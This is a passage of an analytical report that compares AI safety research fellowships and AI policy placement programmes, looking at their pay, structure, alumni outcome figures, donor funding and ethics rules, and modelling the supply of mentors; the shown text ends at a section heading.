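| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | About 21 weeks, hours — | Monthly stipend, amount — | Provided, amount — | — | Berkeley or remote | Yes | — |
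| Astra (Constellation) | September to February, full-time | $8,400 a month | Up to $15,000 a month | — | Berkeley, some in London | No | — |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, full-time | £15,000, plus flights | — | 3–4 | London | No | — |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks, full-time | £6,000–£8,000 | Provided, amount — | — | London | No | Up to 6 months |
| ERA | 10 weeks, hours — | £10,000, plus travel | Provided, amount — | — | Cambridge | No | 6 months or more, for top fellows |
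| SPAR | 3 months, 5–40 hours a week | Volunteer (2025) | — | About 4 | Remote | No | Optional |

The stipends are not directly comparable, because MATS houses its fellows while LASR Labs expects them to pay London rent out of the £15,000. They also change quickly. LASR Labs paid £11,000 for the cohort that Nawab (2026) advertised for last summer, and MATS paid $15,000 for the same season. In a 2024 survey of early MATS alumni, 30% said they would have attended without a stipend. The stipend may matter more than this suggests, because the survey excluded people who couldn't afford to attend.

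MATS has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort, but its low ratio of fellows to mentors doesn't guarantee that fellows get more attention. A LASR Labs team writes one paper together, so each comment from the supervisor can help all three or four members, while a MATS mentor with two fellows may have to follow two separate projects. SPAR's ratio is the number of mentees per project in autumn 2025.

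### From the first week to the extension

Fellows usually spend the first week choosing a project. At LASR Labs, participants study and criticise a handful of proposals, then state their preferences, and staff sort them into teams. In the stream that Anthropic's researchers run at MATS, mentors pitch their ideas at an opening session and fellows try some out for about a week. Whoever pitched the chosen project becomes its primary mentor and the main decision-maker at its milestones, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Other MATS mentors set the general direction before fellows arrive, while some leave the choice almost entirely to the fellow.

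From the second week, a full-time fellow typically has two fixed weekly appointments, one of them with the mentor. The mentor meeting usually lasts about an hour, but the amount of help varies considerably, even within MATS. At the Alignment Research Center, which seeks mathematical explanations of neural network behavior, two or three hours a week is not uncommon, and fellows spend about a quarter of their time working with or learning from other researchers. One biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings and warns applicants, "I will not debug code." Between meetings, fellows send questions by chat, and many mentors promise to answer within a day or so.

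Fellows at MATS, Astra and Pivotal also meet with a research manager, who at Pivotal also helps plan the fellow's career. Some projects in the Anthropic stream also hold short daily meetings without a mentor.

MATS fellows submit a research plan about halfway through the programme. By then they can have some results, and a hopeless project can still be stopped, but in a 12-week programme only about six weeks remain to try something else. One early alumnus complained that the written proposal and a five-minute talk had taken a lot of time away from research.

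Participants spend most of the second half on experiments and writing. MATS fellows present their work at a closing symposium, and LASR Labs teams submit a paper. OpenAI expects a substantial output such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. SPAR ends with an online Demo Day, where mentees show posters, give talks and meet possible employers. In 2025, SPAR also required a report at the midpoint and another at the end.

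The MATS extension typically begins about two weeks later. In autumn 2026, pay rose from $5,000 a month in the main programme to $7,680 in the extension. MATS has published different figures for how many fellows go on:

- MATS told applicants in January 2026 that about 75% of fellows continue.
- MATS told autumn applicants that over 80% of fellows receive an extension.
- MATS now puts acceptance at about 80% of those who apply.

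The first and last figures are consistent if about 94% of fellows apply. The middle figure could describe a different cohort, or someone may have dropped the words "who apply".

Comparing MATS with LASR Labs as a 12-week program against a 13-week one leaves out the MATS extension, which accounts for about 60% of the time fellows spend at MATS. For every 100 fellows, the main phase adds up to 1,200 weeks of work, and 75 six-month extensions add another 1,950.

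### What the alumni figures count

Several programmes advertise that most of their alumni work in the field, but they don't count the same people or the same kind of work:

| Programme | Share | Of whom | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2026 call | 80% | Alumni who graduated before 2025, number — | Working in AI safety or security |
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% | 72 respondents out of about 157 alumni | Working, interning or researching independently on alignment |
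| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 61% | 36 extension fellows | Full-time AI safety work within about five months |
| Astra (Constellation) | Over 80% | First cohort, size — | Now in a full-time AI safety role |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Previous cohorts, number — | Having gone on to work in AI safety or security |

MATS has changed which alumni its 80% figure covers. In its call for summer 2026, MATS applied the figure to alumni in general. In the autumn call, it applied the figure only to those who had graduated before 2025, but the same list included a total of 527 alumni. Multiplying the two gives about 420 people, but the claim covers fewer because the 527 include later graduates. Leaving those graduates out is sensible, since many would still have been in the extension and MATS would have been counting people it was paying. But MATS should give the number of pre-2025 graduates next to the percentage.

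The 2024 survey has the same problem with missing answers as the CyberCorps surveys. Of the 72 respondents, 49% worked or interned in alignment and 29% did independent research. These two groups total about 56 people, which is 36% of all alumni at the time if no one who didn't reply was in the field. If everyone who didn't reply was in the field, the share would be 90%. Independent researchers should also be reported separately, because someone on a short grant is in the field today but has no employer to keep them there. One respondent had tried living on such grants and found it too stressful.

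The follow-up of extension fellows is more complete but very small. The 61% in full-time AI safety work is 22 people. Another eight did some related work, and about six did neither. All of them had passed a second round of selection, so MATS fellows as a whole might have done somewhat worse.

In the 2025 survey, 123 alumni reported what MATS had done for them. They most often named greater research or technical skill (32 people, about a quarter), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Yet *Where do MATS alumni go?* concludes that connections and credentials dominate and that alumni name skill less often. The other three answers do add up to 75 mentions, but one person may have given all three. Skill also came first in the 2024 survey, in which 49% said better skills had helped them in hiring and 38% credited career capital that employers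 could recognise.

The survey's figures on employers are unusable. Of the 106 respondents they cover, roughly 101 are listed at AI safety organisations and 86 at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. At least 81 people, about three quarters of the sample, would have to belong to both groups. Some overlap is reasonable, since a member of Anthropic's safety team could count in both, but this much is implausible. The commentary also gives a lower range for safety organisations than the table does, so the answers were probably sorted incorrectly.

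These percentages can't be used to rank the programmes, because they measure different outcomes over different periods. LASR Labs counts people who have gone on to work in the field, perhaps including some who have since left, while Astra counts only current full-time roles in a single cohort. In the 2025 survey, 83% of one older MATS cohort had published something since the programme, compared with 33% of the newest. This gap may only reflect the time it takes to write papers and get them accepted.

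Conference results need the same care because they can depend on a few papers. Nawab's notice gives LASR Labs's spring 2025 cohort a 50% acceptance rate at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. LASR Labs lists three papers in the main conference that year. If all three came from that cohort, three of its six submissions were accepted, and one more rejection would have lowered the rate to 33%. Satisfaction scores are even less useful for comparison. Pivotal's fellows rate it 8.8 out of 10 for quality, but Pivotal warns that such scores are easy to game and differ from research impact.

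### Fellows who take another fellowship

In the hand count of 647 profiles from MATS, ERA, Pivotal and six other programmes, few fellows had done an earlier fellowship, and 72 profiles (11.1%) showed another one afterwards. The rate among people who have finished is probably higher, because the count includes current participants, who have had no chance to take another fellowship.

| Programme | Profiles | Took a fellowship before | Took a fellowship afterwards |
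|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |

The gap between MATS and ERA is too large to be mostly chance, but it doesn't show that MATS alumni find jobs more easily. Most MATS fellows stay on for the program's extension, which presumably doesn't count as another fellowship. ERA reserves its extension for top fellows, so others who want more paid research have to apply elsewhere. ERA may also attract people earlier in their careers.

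A second fellowship can be worthwhile because it gives a beginner another mentor and project, and two programmes together still last only about five months. But it takes a place that a newcomer could have had. About 13 people had taken one fellowship before and another after. Someone who has already done good work in two programmes may be taking a third because there is no job for them.

The analyst also estimated that about 30 of the 647 (4.5%) worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. That estimate involved AI tools and personal judgement, but MATS's 2024 survey also found only one respondent (1.4%) who described their work as making AI more capable, though MATS later heard from two more. On this evidence, most alumni who join AI companies work on safety.

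### Twelve weeks and one project

The main phase of a technical fellowship is very short compared with training in other professions. The NIH programme that seems to have produced lasting gains in research output kept its trainees for two or three years. With a 12-month extension, though, a MATS fellow works about 2,500 hours in all, more than the 2,000 that a registered apprenticeship requires. Most of those hours come after the point when MATS expects fellows to work with high autonomy, so they provide plenty of practice but perhaps not much more correction.

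Fellows' small number of projects may be a bigger problem than their limited hours. An obstetrician quickly sees the results of many births a year, but a fellow usually chooses one research question and learns, at best, whether that choice worked out. Neither the fellow nor the mentor can easily tell good judgement from luck based on one result.

Some programmes already give fellows more cases on which to test their judgement. Most fellows at the Alignment Research Center work on several projects. LASR Labs has participants judge a handful of proposals in the first week, though they won't find out how the rejected ones would have turned out. In a large cohort, each fellow could also write down predictions for ten other fellows' experiments at the midpoint and check them at the closing symposium. This would require almost no extra resources and give everyone ten small tests of judgement within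 the same 12 weeks.

MATS has no obvious equivalent of the way hospitals hand over individual tasks to trainees. It describes fellows becoming more independent over the programme, but its main formal decision is whether to grant an extension. About 80% of fellows who apply for an extension at MATS get one, and about 90% did in Pivotal's last cohort. The extension decision covers the person and the project as a whole, so it doesn't establish whether the fellow can safely start an expensive training run or accept an AI agent's code without someone else checking it. The midpoint review would be a good time for a mentor to settle such questions task by task.

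Many fellows are more experienced than medical graduates starting on their first ward. In the 2024 MATS survey, 20% of respondents had a doctorate and another 40% had a master's degree. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists seven people in the technical track, including an engineer who had helped build a large language model from scratch and a researcher with a doctorate in alignment who had already completed both LASR Labs and MATS. People with that much experience need a new problem and new contacts more than lessons in how to do research. CeMENT, the two-day workshop for economists, also helped people who were already working researchers, so a short programme can plausibly change the careers of experienced fellows.

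This reply is weaker for beginners. The other 40% in the MATS survey had at most a bachelor's degree, although some may have been partway through a doctorate, and ERA's seven included an undergraduate. For such fellows, these 9 to 13 weeks may be their first full-time research. The longest programme, the MATS Residency, can last two years and takes up to 30 people a year, but MATS wants applicants who already have a substantial body of work. Experienced researchers may well need that long for an ambitious project, but a beginner who doesn't get an extension has no programme of similar length.

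### Fellowships as job trials

A fellowship also lets an employer watch someone work before deciding whether to hire them. The employer should learn far more from twelve weeks on a real project than from a five-hour test, especially about what the person does when an experiment fails. Fellows in MATS's Anthropic stream frequently receive funding and mentorship to finish their projects afterwards, and often go on to jobs at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. LASR Labs reports that many alumni have continued working with their supervisors. Astra employs staff to help fellows move into full-time roles.

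A fellowship that taught very little could still help by showing employers which unknown applicants can do the work and by letting unsuitable ones leave early. If this is a fellowship's main use, criticism of its length is weaker. An employer could test whether fellowships help in this way by comparing people hired from them with those hired in the usual way, looking at their work after a year and at how many had left. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI safety.

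A trial can also hinder learning. A fellow who hopes for an offer has good reason to pick a project that is likely to produce a paper in time, even if a riskier question would teach more. And the trial tests only the work the programme allows. OpenAI's fellows, for example, have no internal access, so they can't show how well they would handle the company's own code.

MATS relies on donors. At the current stipend and autumn's computing rate, it spends up to about $41,000 on each fellow over 12 weeks, not counting housing, staff and mentors. When a fellow then joins an AI company, donors have paid for much of that company's recruitment. They may think this worthwhile if the fellow makes the company's models safer, but they could reasonably ask the company to share the cost.

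### Which form suits whom

SPAR suits people who want to find out whether they like research before they give up a job or a degree. A project usually takes 65 to 260 hours over 13 weeks, which is enough to try the work. Some participants go on to other programmes. The profile analysis found 13 direct moves between SPAR and MATS, more than between MATS and any other programme. Because SPAR is a volunteer programme, it is harder for people who need paid work in the same hours.

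LASR Labs is a good choice for an engineer who has never published. Participants work in teams with a fixed goal and a paper submission deadline, and teammates can catch mistakes between meetings with the supervisor. But an employer can't easily tell from a four-author paper who did what, so it helps if participants keep a record of their own work.

MATS, Pivotal and ERA are a better fit for someone who wants an individual project, though the mentor may matter more than which of these programmes they join. Pivotal tells applicants that a strong match with a mentor can often count for more than their background. In the 2024 MATS survey, 72% of alumni said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. The least helpful mentors generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. ERA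 matches fellows with mentors only after admission, so applicants are less able to choose it for a particular mentor.

Astra and the OpenAI fellowship last about five months, and fellows don't have to pass another review partway through to stay for the full term. This suits projects that need a lot of computing or may fail once before they work. The two company programmes are the natural choice for people who want to work with those companies' researchers, provided they check which track they are joining.

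Before accepting an offer, an applicant could ask how many hours a week the mentor spent with each of their last few fellows, and what happened to those who did not get an extension. About a quarter of MATS fellows leave after the main phase, and their results would show what fellows gain from 10 or 12 weeks without the year that may follow.

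## How AI policy training programmes compare

A technical fellow usually spends three months on one research question, while a fellow in a busy Senate office may prepare a senator for a different hearing almost every week. Policy programmes differ from one another just as widely. Some teach people to analyse policy problems, while others place them in an institution to learn how it makes decisions. People who are good at one of these are not necessarily good at the other.

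### Research fellowships and embedded placements

GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, run research fellowships of about three months. A fellow works on a policy question with an experienced researcher and typically finishes with a paper or memo. This is good practice in narrowing a question and weighing evidence, but a fellow can complete it without seeing an official decide not to act on a sound memo because of considerations it didn't cover.

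Embedded placements, such as those that Horizon and TechCongress arrange, teach people about those reasons. Talos, which trains people for European AI policy, combines a course with placements. Its fellows start by studying part-time and meeting policymakers in Brussels, and some then work at a think tank for several months. They see more of European policymaking than they would in a classroom, but less than they would working at the European Commission.

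Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort. The TechCongress terms below are also for 2027, except for the senior stipend, which is undated.

| Programme and level | Usual experience | Length | Annual rate of pay | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, junior fellow | Under 3 years, no doctorate | 6 months | $78,000 | Think tank |
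| Horizon, fellow | 3 years or more, or a doctorate | 12 months | $130,000 | Agency, Congress or think tank |
| Horizon, senior fellow | 12 years or more | 12 months | $190,000 or more | Agency, Congress or think tank |
| TechCongress, early-career | 2 to 6 years | 10 months | $78,000 | Congress |
| TechCongress, senior | 8 years or more | 12 months | $96,750 | Congress |

Horizon may renew a placement for a second term. Neither programme requires previous policy experience. Both pay their fellows directly, so the host gets a full-time worker for free. GovAI's summer stipend in Washington works out at $7,000 a month, slightly more than the $6,500 an early-career TechCongress fellow receives.

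Pay differs widely between the two embedded programmes. An engineer with ten years' experience could earn $130,000 in a congressional office through Horizon, or $96,750 through TechCongress. Horizon also contributes $17,000 towards benefits, while TechCongress offers early-career fellows up to $425 a month for health insurance (*The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*).

Higher pay widens the pool of applicants but could make it harder to keep fellows in government. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not want to attract people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. At the time most fellows earned $105,000. A legislative assistant in Congress usually earns well below $130,000, so a Horizon fellow may now have to take a substantial pay cut to accept that job.

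### From application to a desk

Horizon's applicants answer written questions, sit interviews and complete a short paid work test. Most offers to those who applied by 30 August 2026 should go out by the end of November. Successful applicants train part-time and remotely from January to March, so they can keep their current jobs. They study how the federal government works and practise writing memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people from across the policy field.

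Matching takes place in April and May. Fellows decide which hosts to approach, and Horizon arranges introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most fellows receive several offers. The placement and salary typically start in the summer, nearly a year after the application. Horizon also runs a faster scheme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with policy experience in the executive branch as soon as possible.

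TechCongress trains and matches fellows after they move to Washington. According to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, fellows spend three weeks on legislative procedure, memo writing, oversight letters and visits to companies and civil society groups. They spend the next three weeks meeting congressional offices until they find a placement. This takes up six weeks of a ten-month fellowship, though TechCongress pays fellows throughout. Horizon's arrangement leaves more time with the host and suits people who can't leave a job early, while TechCongress lets fellows meet several offices in person before they choose one.

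Fellows in both programmes largely choose their own placements, but while a newcomer can fairly easily judge an office's subject matter, they can't easily judge whether its staff treat each other well. *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018) found that some fellows had ended up in dysfunctional offices, and that fellows wanted the programme's staff to give much more direct advice on placements. TechCongress, which has well over 100 alumni, could ask every fellow who leaves an office whether they would recommend the supervisor, and share the answers with the next cohort.

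### What fellows do and who corrects them

Shorr interviewed ten of the first TechCongress fellows and seven of their supervisors. Seven fellows had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had helped prepare hearings, five had used meetings with outside groups, and only two had worked on bills. Meetings suited the fellows especially well because a technologist can tell when a lobbyist's account of a product makes no sense.

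In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Nickelson describes a year on Senator Ben Ray Luján's commerce team. Almost every week, the commerce committee held a hearing or a markup, a session in which members amend bills. For each one the senator planned to attend, the team spent two to five days on a briefing memo. They researched the topic and the witnesses, met interested groups and wrote questions that a senator could ask and have answered within five minutes. The fellow also drafted legislation with offices of both parties and wrote oversight letters.

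The short research fellowships lack this kind of repeated practice, in which a memo has a reader with a deadline and a hearing shows within days whether the questions worked. But the amount of practice depends on the host. Halfway through the year, Nickelson met another fellow whose committee had not yet held its first markup, while Luján's committee had reached its twelfth. Before choosing a host, fellows could ask how many hearings and markups it held the year before.

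Fellows tend to have their mistakes corrected on the job. A TechCongress fellow reports directly to a senior member of staff, such as a legislative director, and Horizon leaves supervision entirely to the host. One of the fellows Shorr interviewed learned by watching colleagues and taking over small tasks from them, with "no deliberate teaching on the part of the office". At first, colleagues probably spent longer fixing the fellow's work than they would have spent doing it themselves. But fellows and supervisors agreed that newcomers could take on real responsibility within a month or two.

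Embedded placements resemble apprenticeships more than most AI safety fellowships do. They depend on a supervisor who has time to fix poor drafts, and the host must provide that time even though it pays no salary. An overloaded office may stop giving difficult work to a fellow who needs a lot of correction.

Technical depth was less of an advantage than fellows expected. One supervisor said fellows often lacked a "political filter", the habit of asking whether a good idea would get any attention or matter to voters at home. A fellow with more policy experience than most credited their success more to being an activist than a technologist. Another took a while to realise that staff who spent a whole day in conversation were collecting competing views for someone with the power to decide. A short course can describe these habits, but people seem to learn them mainly on the job.

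Shorr's evidence has limits. The evaluator worked with the founder of TechCongress, did not set out to look for weaknesses and put the suggested corrections in a separate confidential report. Half of the fellows were still in their placements. The interviews describe well how people learn in Congress, but they can't show that fellows perform better than new staff hired in the usual way.

### Where fellows go afterwards

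In its 2027 call, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reports a matching rate of nearly 100% and says over 90% of alumni move into full-time policy and government roles after the fellowship. It doesn't say how many alumni there are or how long after the fellowship it counted them. In an early 2026 job advertisement, Horizon said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, with another 35 joining that year. Some of the 80 were probably still in their placements, so the number of alumni was smaller. If there were 60 alumni, 90% would be 54 people.

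An earlier assessment, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, was even more favourable. Founders Pledge wrote it for donors when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, and it reports that everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service. The fellows Founders Pledge interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

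Horizon's admissions policy also raises these figures. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the programme has to select people willing to work for public-sector salaries in the long run. That is sensible if the aim is to staff the government, but it means Horizon chooses people partly for the outcome it reports.

TechCongress looks much less successful if only congressional jobs are counted. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 (27%) of the 130 fellows it had placed by December 2025 had become full-time congressional staff. According to its guidance for applicants, about a third of fellows stay in the legislative or executive branch, a third join think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs that involve more policy.

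Most of the difference from Horizon may come from what each organisation counts. Horizon's figure covers "policy and government", which presumably includes think tanks. By that definition, about two thirds of TechCongress alumni would be in the field, and nearly all would be if policy jobs in companies also counted. TechCongress claims in an undated recruitment notice that over two thirds stay in the "public sector", which matches the guidance only if that sector includes think tanks and civil society groups.

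A funder who wants more expertise inside government should therefore ask Horizon how many alumni are on a government payroll. The 27% figure for Congress is unusually informative because it has a numerator, a denominator and a narrow definition. However, it may count everyone who ever became a staff member, including people who have since left.

Research fellowships are harder to compare on this point. GovAI names organisations that its alumni have joined, but a list of employers doesn't show what share of fellows joined them. A programme that trains analysts also shouldn't necessarily aim to place a high share of its fellows in government.

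### The longer record

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress as fellows since 1973, and it later extended the fellowships to federal agencies. Most fellows have a doctorate and serve for a year or two. AAAS has told applicants that roughly 40% to 50% of each class stay in policy work, 20% to 25% return to the sector they came from, and the rest try something new.

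That is about half of Horizon's rate, but AAAS recruits many people with academic careers to return to, and it doesn't regard their return as a failure. A chemist who has spent a year working in the Senate may go back to a university and advise officials for decades. The AAAS programme has also run through many changes of government, whereas the oldest Horizon placements date from 2022. Horizon's rate could easily fall as its first fellows reach the age at which people leave Washington for better pay or housing.

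The Presidential Management Fellows programme did the same job with government money. It began in 1977 as an internship scheme and hired people with recent graduate degrees for two years. Agencies gave fellows a manager, paid them on the government scale and could then move them into permanent posts without another open competition. Fellows therefore avoided the pay cut and second job search that many privately funded fellows face.

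In February 2025 President Trump directed OPM, in a single executive order, to close the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had lasted almost half a century under presidents of both parties. Fellows were also exposed to that year's job cuts, because their two years counted as a trial period in which an agency could dismiss them fairly easily. Even a high retention rate among earlier fellows would not have helped people who had just been selected.

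### Constraints that technical programmes rarely face

Citizenship rules limit whom US policy programmes can admit. TechCongress requires citizenship, except for people eligible for a scheme that protects some immigrants who arrived as children. Executive agencies generally hire only citizens. A foreign researcher who could join MATS may therefore have no route into a US government placement, and might do better with a research fellowship or a programme in their own country.

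Security clearances further limit where fellows can be placed. TechCongress fellows don't need one, but committees that handle classified material may be reluctant to host fellows without it. Some fellows start outside government. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* describes a graduate who was due to start at a security think tank before moving to the executive branch. Whatever the reason, a think tank is a useful place to learn while an agency completes its checks.

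Fellows must also live in Washington. TechCongress does not allow remote placements, because staff accompany members to hearings and votes. It pays up to $2,000 for relocation and another $2,000 for the first month's accommodation, which may not be enough for someone with a family.

Elections change which offices want a fellow. The member's committee assignments decided seven of the ten hosting decisions that Shorr examined, and those assignments change with each new Congress. Some of a fellow's knowledge is also specific to one office. A fellow who has learned how one senator likes memos written, and whom to call on the committee staff, loses some of that advantage if the senator retires, but keeps an understanding of procedure and perhaps the contacts. To build lasting skills, a programme could have fellows spend a few weeks in an office of the other party or chamber, though hosts may not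 like to share them.

Hiring freezes hurt embedded fellows less than they hurt CyberCorps scholars, who had promised to find government jobs and then could not. A nonprofit can keep paying its fellows whether or not the host has a budget for staff, and the fellows owe nothing if no permanent post appears. But when the placement ends, a freeze may still prevent the host from hiring a fellow it wants to keep. Horizon can also place fellows in think tanks, but if most fellows went there, the programme would be training analysts instead of officials.

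### What donors might gain

Private salaries protect fellows from a hiring freeze but raise the question of what the donor gets in return. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises an October 2023 Politico report that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Each of the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation had such a fellow. A fourth senator, who was planning a licensing system for AI, had one who came straight from OpenAI.

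Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules on harm AI was already causing. They also pointed to ties between leading AI companies and Open Philanthropy, which had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

Money from the same source was important to Horizon. Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and gave almost $3 million for its first class. Good Ventures, another of the same donors' organisations, gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon had spent only $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

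Zwetsloot replied that Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the start. Horizon takes no policy positions, lets the host direct the fellow's work, and refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. Horizon later told the Washington Examiner that its fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. It also noted that some fellows had published criticism of the apocalyptic AI arguments that critics associate with Horizon's funders.

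This reply is a good answer to the charge that donors give fellows instructions, for which neither article offers evidence, but a weaker answer to the worry about selection. A donor who thinks AI is the most important issue in politics can get it more attention without telling fellows what to write. Few congressional offices can afford a specialist on anything, so paying for people who know and care about AI is enough, even if they disagree about what to do.

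Export controls on advanced chips show how hard it is to trace a fellow's influence on policy. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk support the controls, and two of Horizon's published profiles describe fellows who worked on them. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in 2025 to give American customers priority for the most advanced chips. But many national security conservatives favour such measures for their own reasons, and Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped. The fellow may have changed the bill, improved its wording or had no role in it.

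An office that goes without a donor-funded fellow rarely has a neutral expert instead. It still has to meet companies' lobbyists, and without a technologist it relies on them more and is less likely to notice when they mislead it. I expect most offices to be better informed with the fellow, even one paid by a donor with a cause, but the public still has an interest in knowing who pays.

### Rules on conflicts and disclosure

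Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner both trace these arrangements to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. That law covers exchanges with executive agencies, but the House and Senate set their own conditions for fellows in Congress.

The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) allows an office to accept a fellow paid by someone else, provided the programme mainly benefits the fellow's education and gives no undue advantage to special interests. The member should not assign the fellow duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsoring organisation.

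The Senate also requires disclosure. The *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires anyone who works full-time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year without being a government employee to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If the pay comes from outside the government and the work lasts more than four weeks, the supervisor must report the source and amount of the pay at the start, every quarter and at the end. Well-paid fellows must also disclose their own finances, and the Senate Ethics Committee (2021) set the pay threshold for this at $132,552 for 2021.

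Offices have often ignored these rules. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, compared the Senate's files with published lists of fellows. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* reports that only 30% of 230 AAAS placements in the Senate between 2008 and 2018 had both required forms on file. For the 2017–18 class, the figure was 50%. About 14% of the forms the Senate received from April 2016 to July 2018 left out the source of the money. The House required no such reports.

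In POGO's clearest example of an apparent conflict, the American Nuclear Society paid a fellow $60,000 while the fellow worked on an energy bill for a Senate committee. The society had lobbied for nuclear measures that became part of the bill, and it endorsed the resulting bill. POGO did not accuse the society of placing the fellow there to advance those measures.

The rules fit that case much better than they fit Horizon. The nuclear society was both the sponsor and a likely beneficiary. Horizon sponsors its fellows but has no obvious gain from a law on chips or AI licensing. Its donors may care a great deal about such a law without making money from it. POGO found that a Senate form needs to name only the organisation that pays the fellow, so a form that names Horizon need not identify Horizon's own funders.

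Programmes can go further than the rules require. TechCongress accepts no corporate money, limits any single funder to 20% of its budget and has fellows sign a statement that they have no conflicts of interest, including through their partner's finances. POGO, which also places fellows in Congress, publishes each fellow's stipend and host office and limits its contact with fellows to pay, personnel matters and administration.

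An AI policy programme could adopt all of these measures and list its main donors beside each placement. The limit on contact would have the biggest drawback, because a fellow whose supervisor is overloaded may need somebody outside the office to read a draft. The programme could pay a retired congressional staffer to do that. The staffer would not report to the programme's donors and would promise to keep the fellow's work confidential.

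## Adding supervisors and first jobs

A field that wants to train many more people needs many more supervisors. A programme can pay a retired congressional staffer to read one fellow's drafts, but at that scale most supervisors have to come from earlier trainees. Those trainees need jobs in the meantime, or they will leave the field before they can supervise anyone.

### A small model of mentor supply

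Next year's mentors are this year's mentors, minus those who leave, plus past trainees who have become ready to mentor:

M(t + 1) = (1 − d) × M(t) + s × r × M(t + 1 − k)

Here M is the number of mentors in a given year, d is the share who leave each year, and r is the number of people each mentor trains in a year. s is the share of trainees who become mentors, and k is the number of years they take to do so.

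In this illustrative example, a field has 100 mentors, who each train two people a year. Every year 10% of the mentors leave, and 10% of trainees become mentors four years after their training. The field trained 200 people in each of the last few years. In the first year it loses 10 mentors and gains 20, so it ends the year with 110. Each row of the table changes only one thing.

| What changes | Mentors after five years | People trained over the five years |
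|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 143 | 1,180 |
| 5% of mentors leave each year, not 10% | 171 | 1,290 |
| Each mentor trains four people a year, not two | 183 | 2,440 |
| 20% of new trainees become mentors, not 10% | 183 | 1,220 |
| Ten senior people a year join from other fields | 186 | 1,360 |
| New trainees become mentors after two years, not four | 194 | 1,390 |
| 20% of all trainees become mentors, including those already trained | 235 | 1,540 |

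Of the three changes that affect only new trainees, the shorter wait adds the most mentors over five years. Doubling the group size adds the same number of mentors as doubling the share who become mentors, because the model multiplies the two. But the larger groups also produce 1,220 more graduates, who all need jobs. From the sixth year, both of these changes have added more mentors than the shorter wait.

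The biggest gain comes from persuading alumni to become mentors, because the field doesn't have to wait four years for them. A funder who wants quick results should start there. Senior entrants also help quickly, and fifty of them over five years add slightly more mentors than doubling the size of every group does.

The model assumes that people learn as much in a large group as in a small one. If doubling the group size halved the share who became mentors, the field would still end up with 143 mentors, but with twice as many graduates.

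### Residency caps and clinical preceptors

US medicine has more applicants than training places. In 2024 about 45,000 applicants competed for roughly 38,500 first-year places in the national matching scheme. Medicare pays hospitals to train residents, but in 1997, when many advisers expected a surplus of doctors, Congress capped the number of residents Medicare would fund at each existing teaching hospital, roughly at the 1996 level. Hospitals could still train more at their own expense, and GAO found that about 70% of teaching hospitals exceeded at least one of their caps in 2018. The cap therefore slowed growth without stopping it, and it kept most of the public money where residents had trained in the 1990s.

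Hospitals don't always use funded residency places as the funder hoped. In 2005 the government moved about 3,000 unused places to other hospitals, partly to increase rural training and primary care. Candice Chen and colleagues found that only 12 of the 304 hospitals that gained places were rural, and that training outside primary care grew about twice as fast as training within it. Congress has since funded 1,000 new places, in yearly batches from 2023, and the first residents in them could not finish before 2026.

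Medical and nursing students also need experienced doctors and nurses as preceptors. Many preceptors are unpaid, and teaching slows them down. US nursing schools turned away more than 65,000 qualified applications in 2023, citing shortages of teachers, clinical sites and preceptors among the reasons. The number of people turned away was smaller because some applied to several schools.

Paying for supervision seems to help. Between 2012 and 2018, Medicare offered five hospitals a total of up to $200 million for the clinical training of nurse practitioners and similar specialists, and much of the money went on clinical supervisors (preceptors). Enrolment and graduations rose at the partner nursing schools, and the official evaluation attributed part of the increase to the payments.

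But payment can also move supervisors from one school to another without adding any. In 2007 a Caribbean medical school agreed to pay New York's public hospitals up to $100 million over ten years for student placements, and local medical schools feared that their own students would lose placements. A funder who pays AI safety mentors should therefore check whether the total number of trainees rises or mentors have only switched programmes.

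### Why MATS can reject mentors

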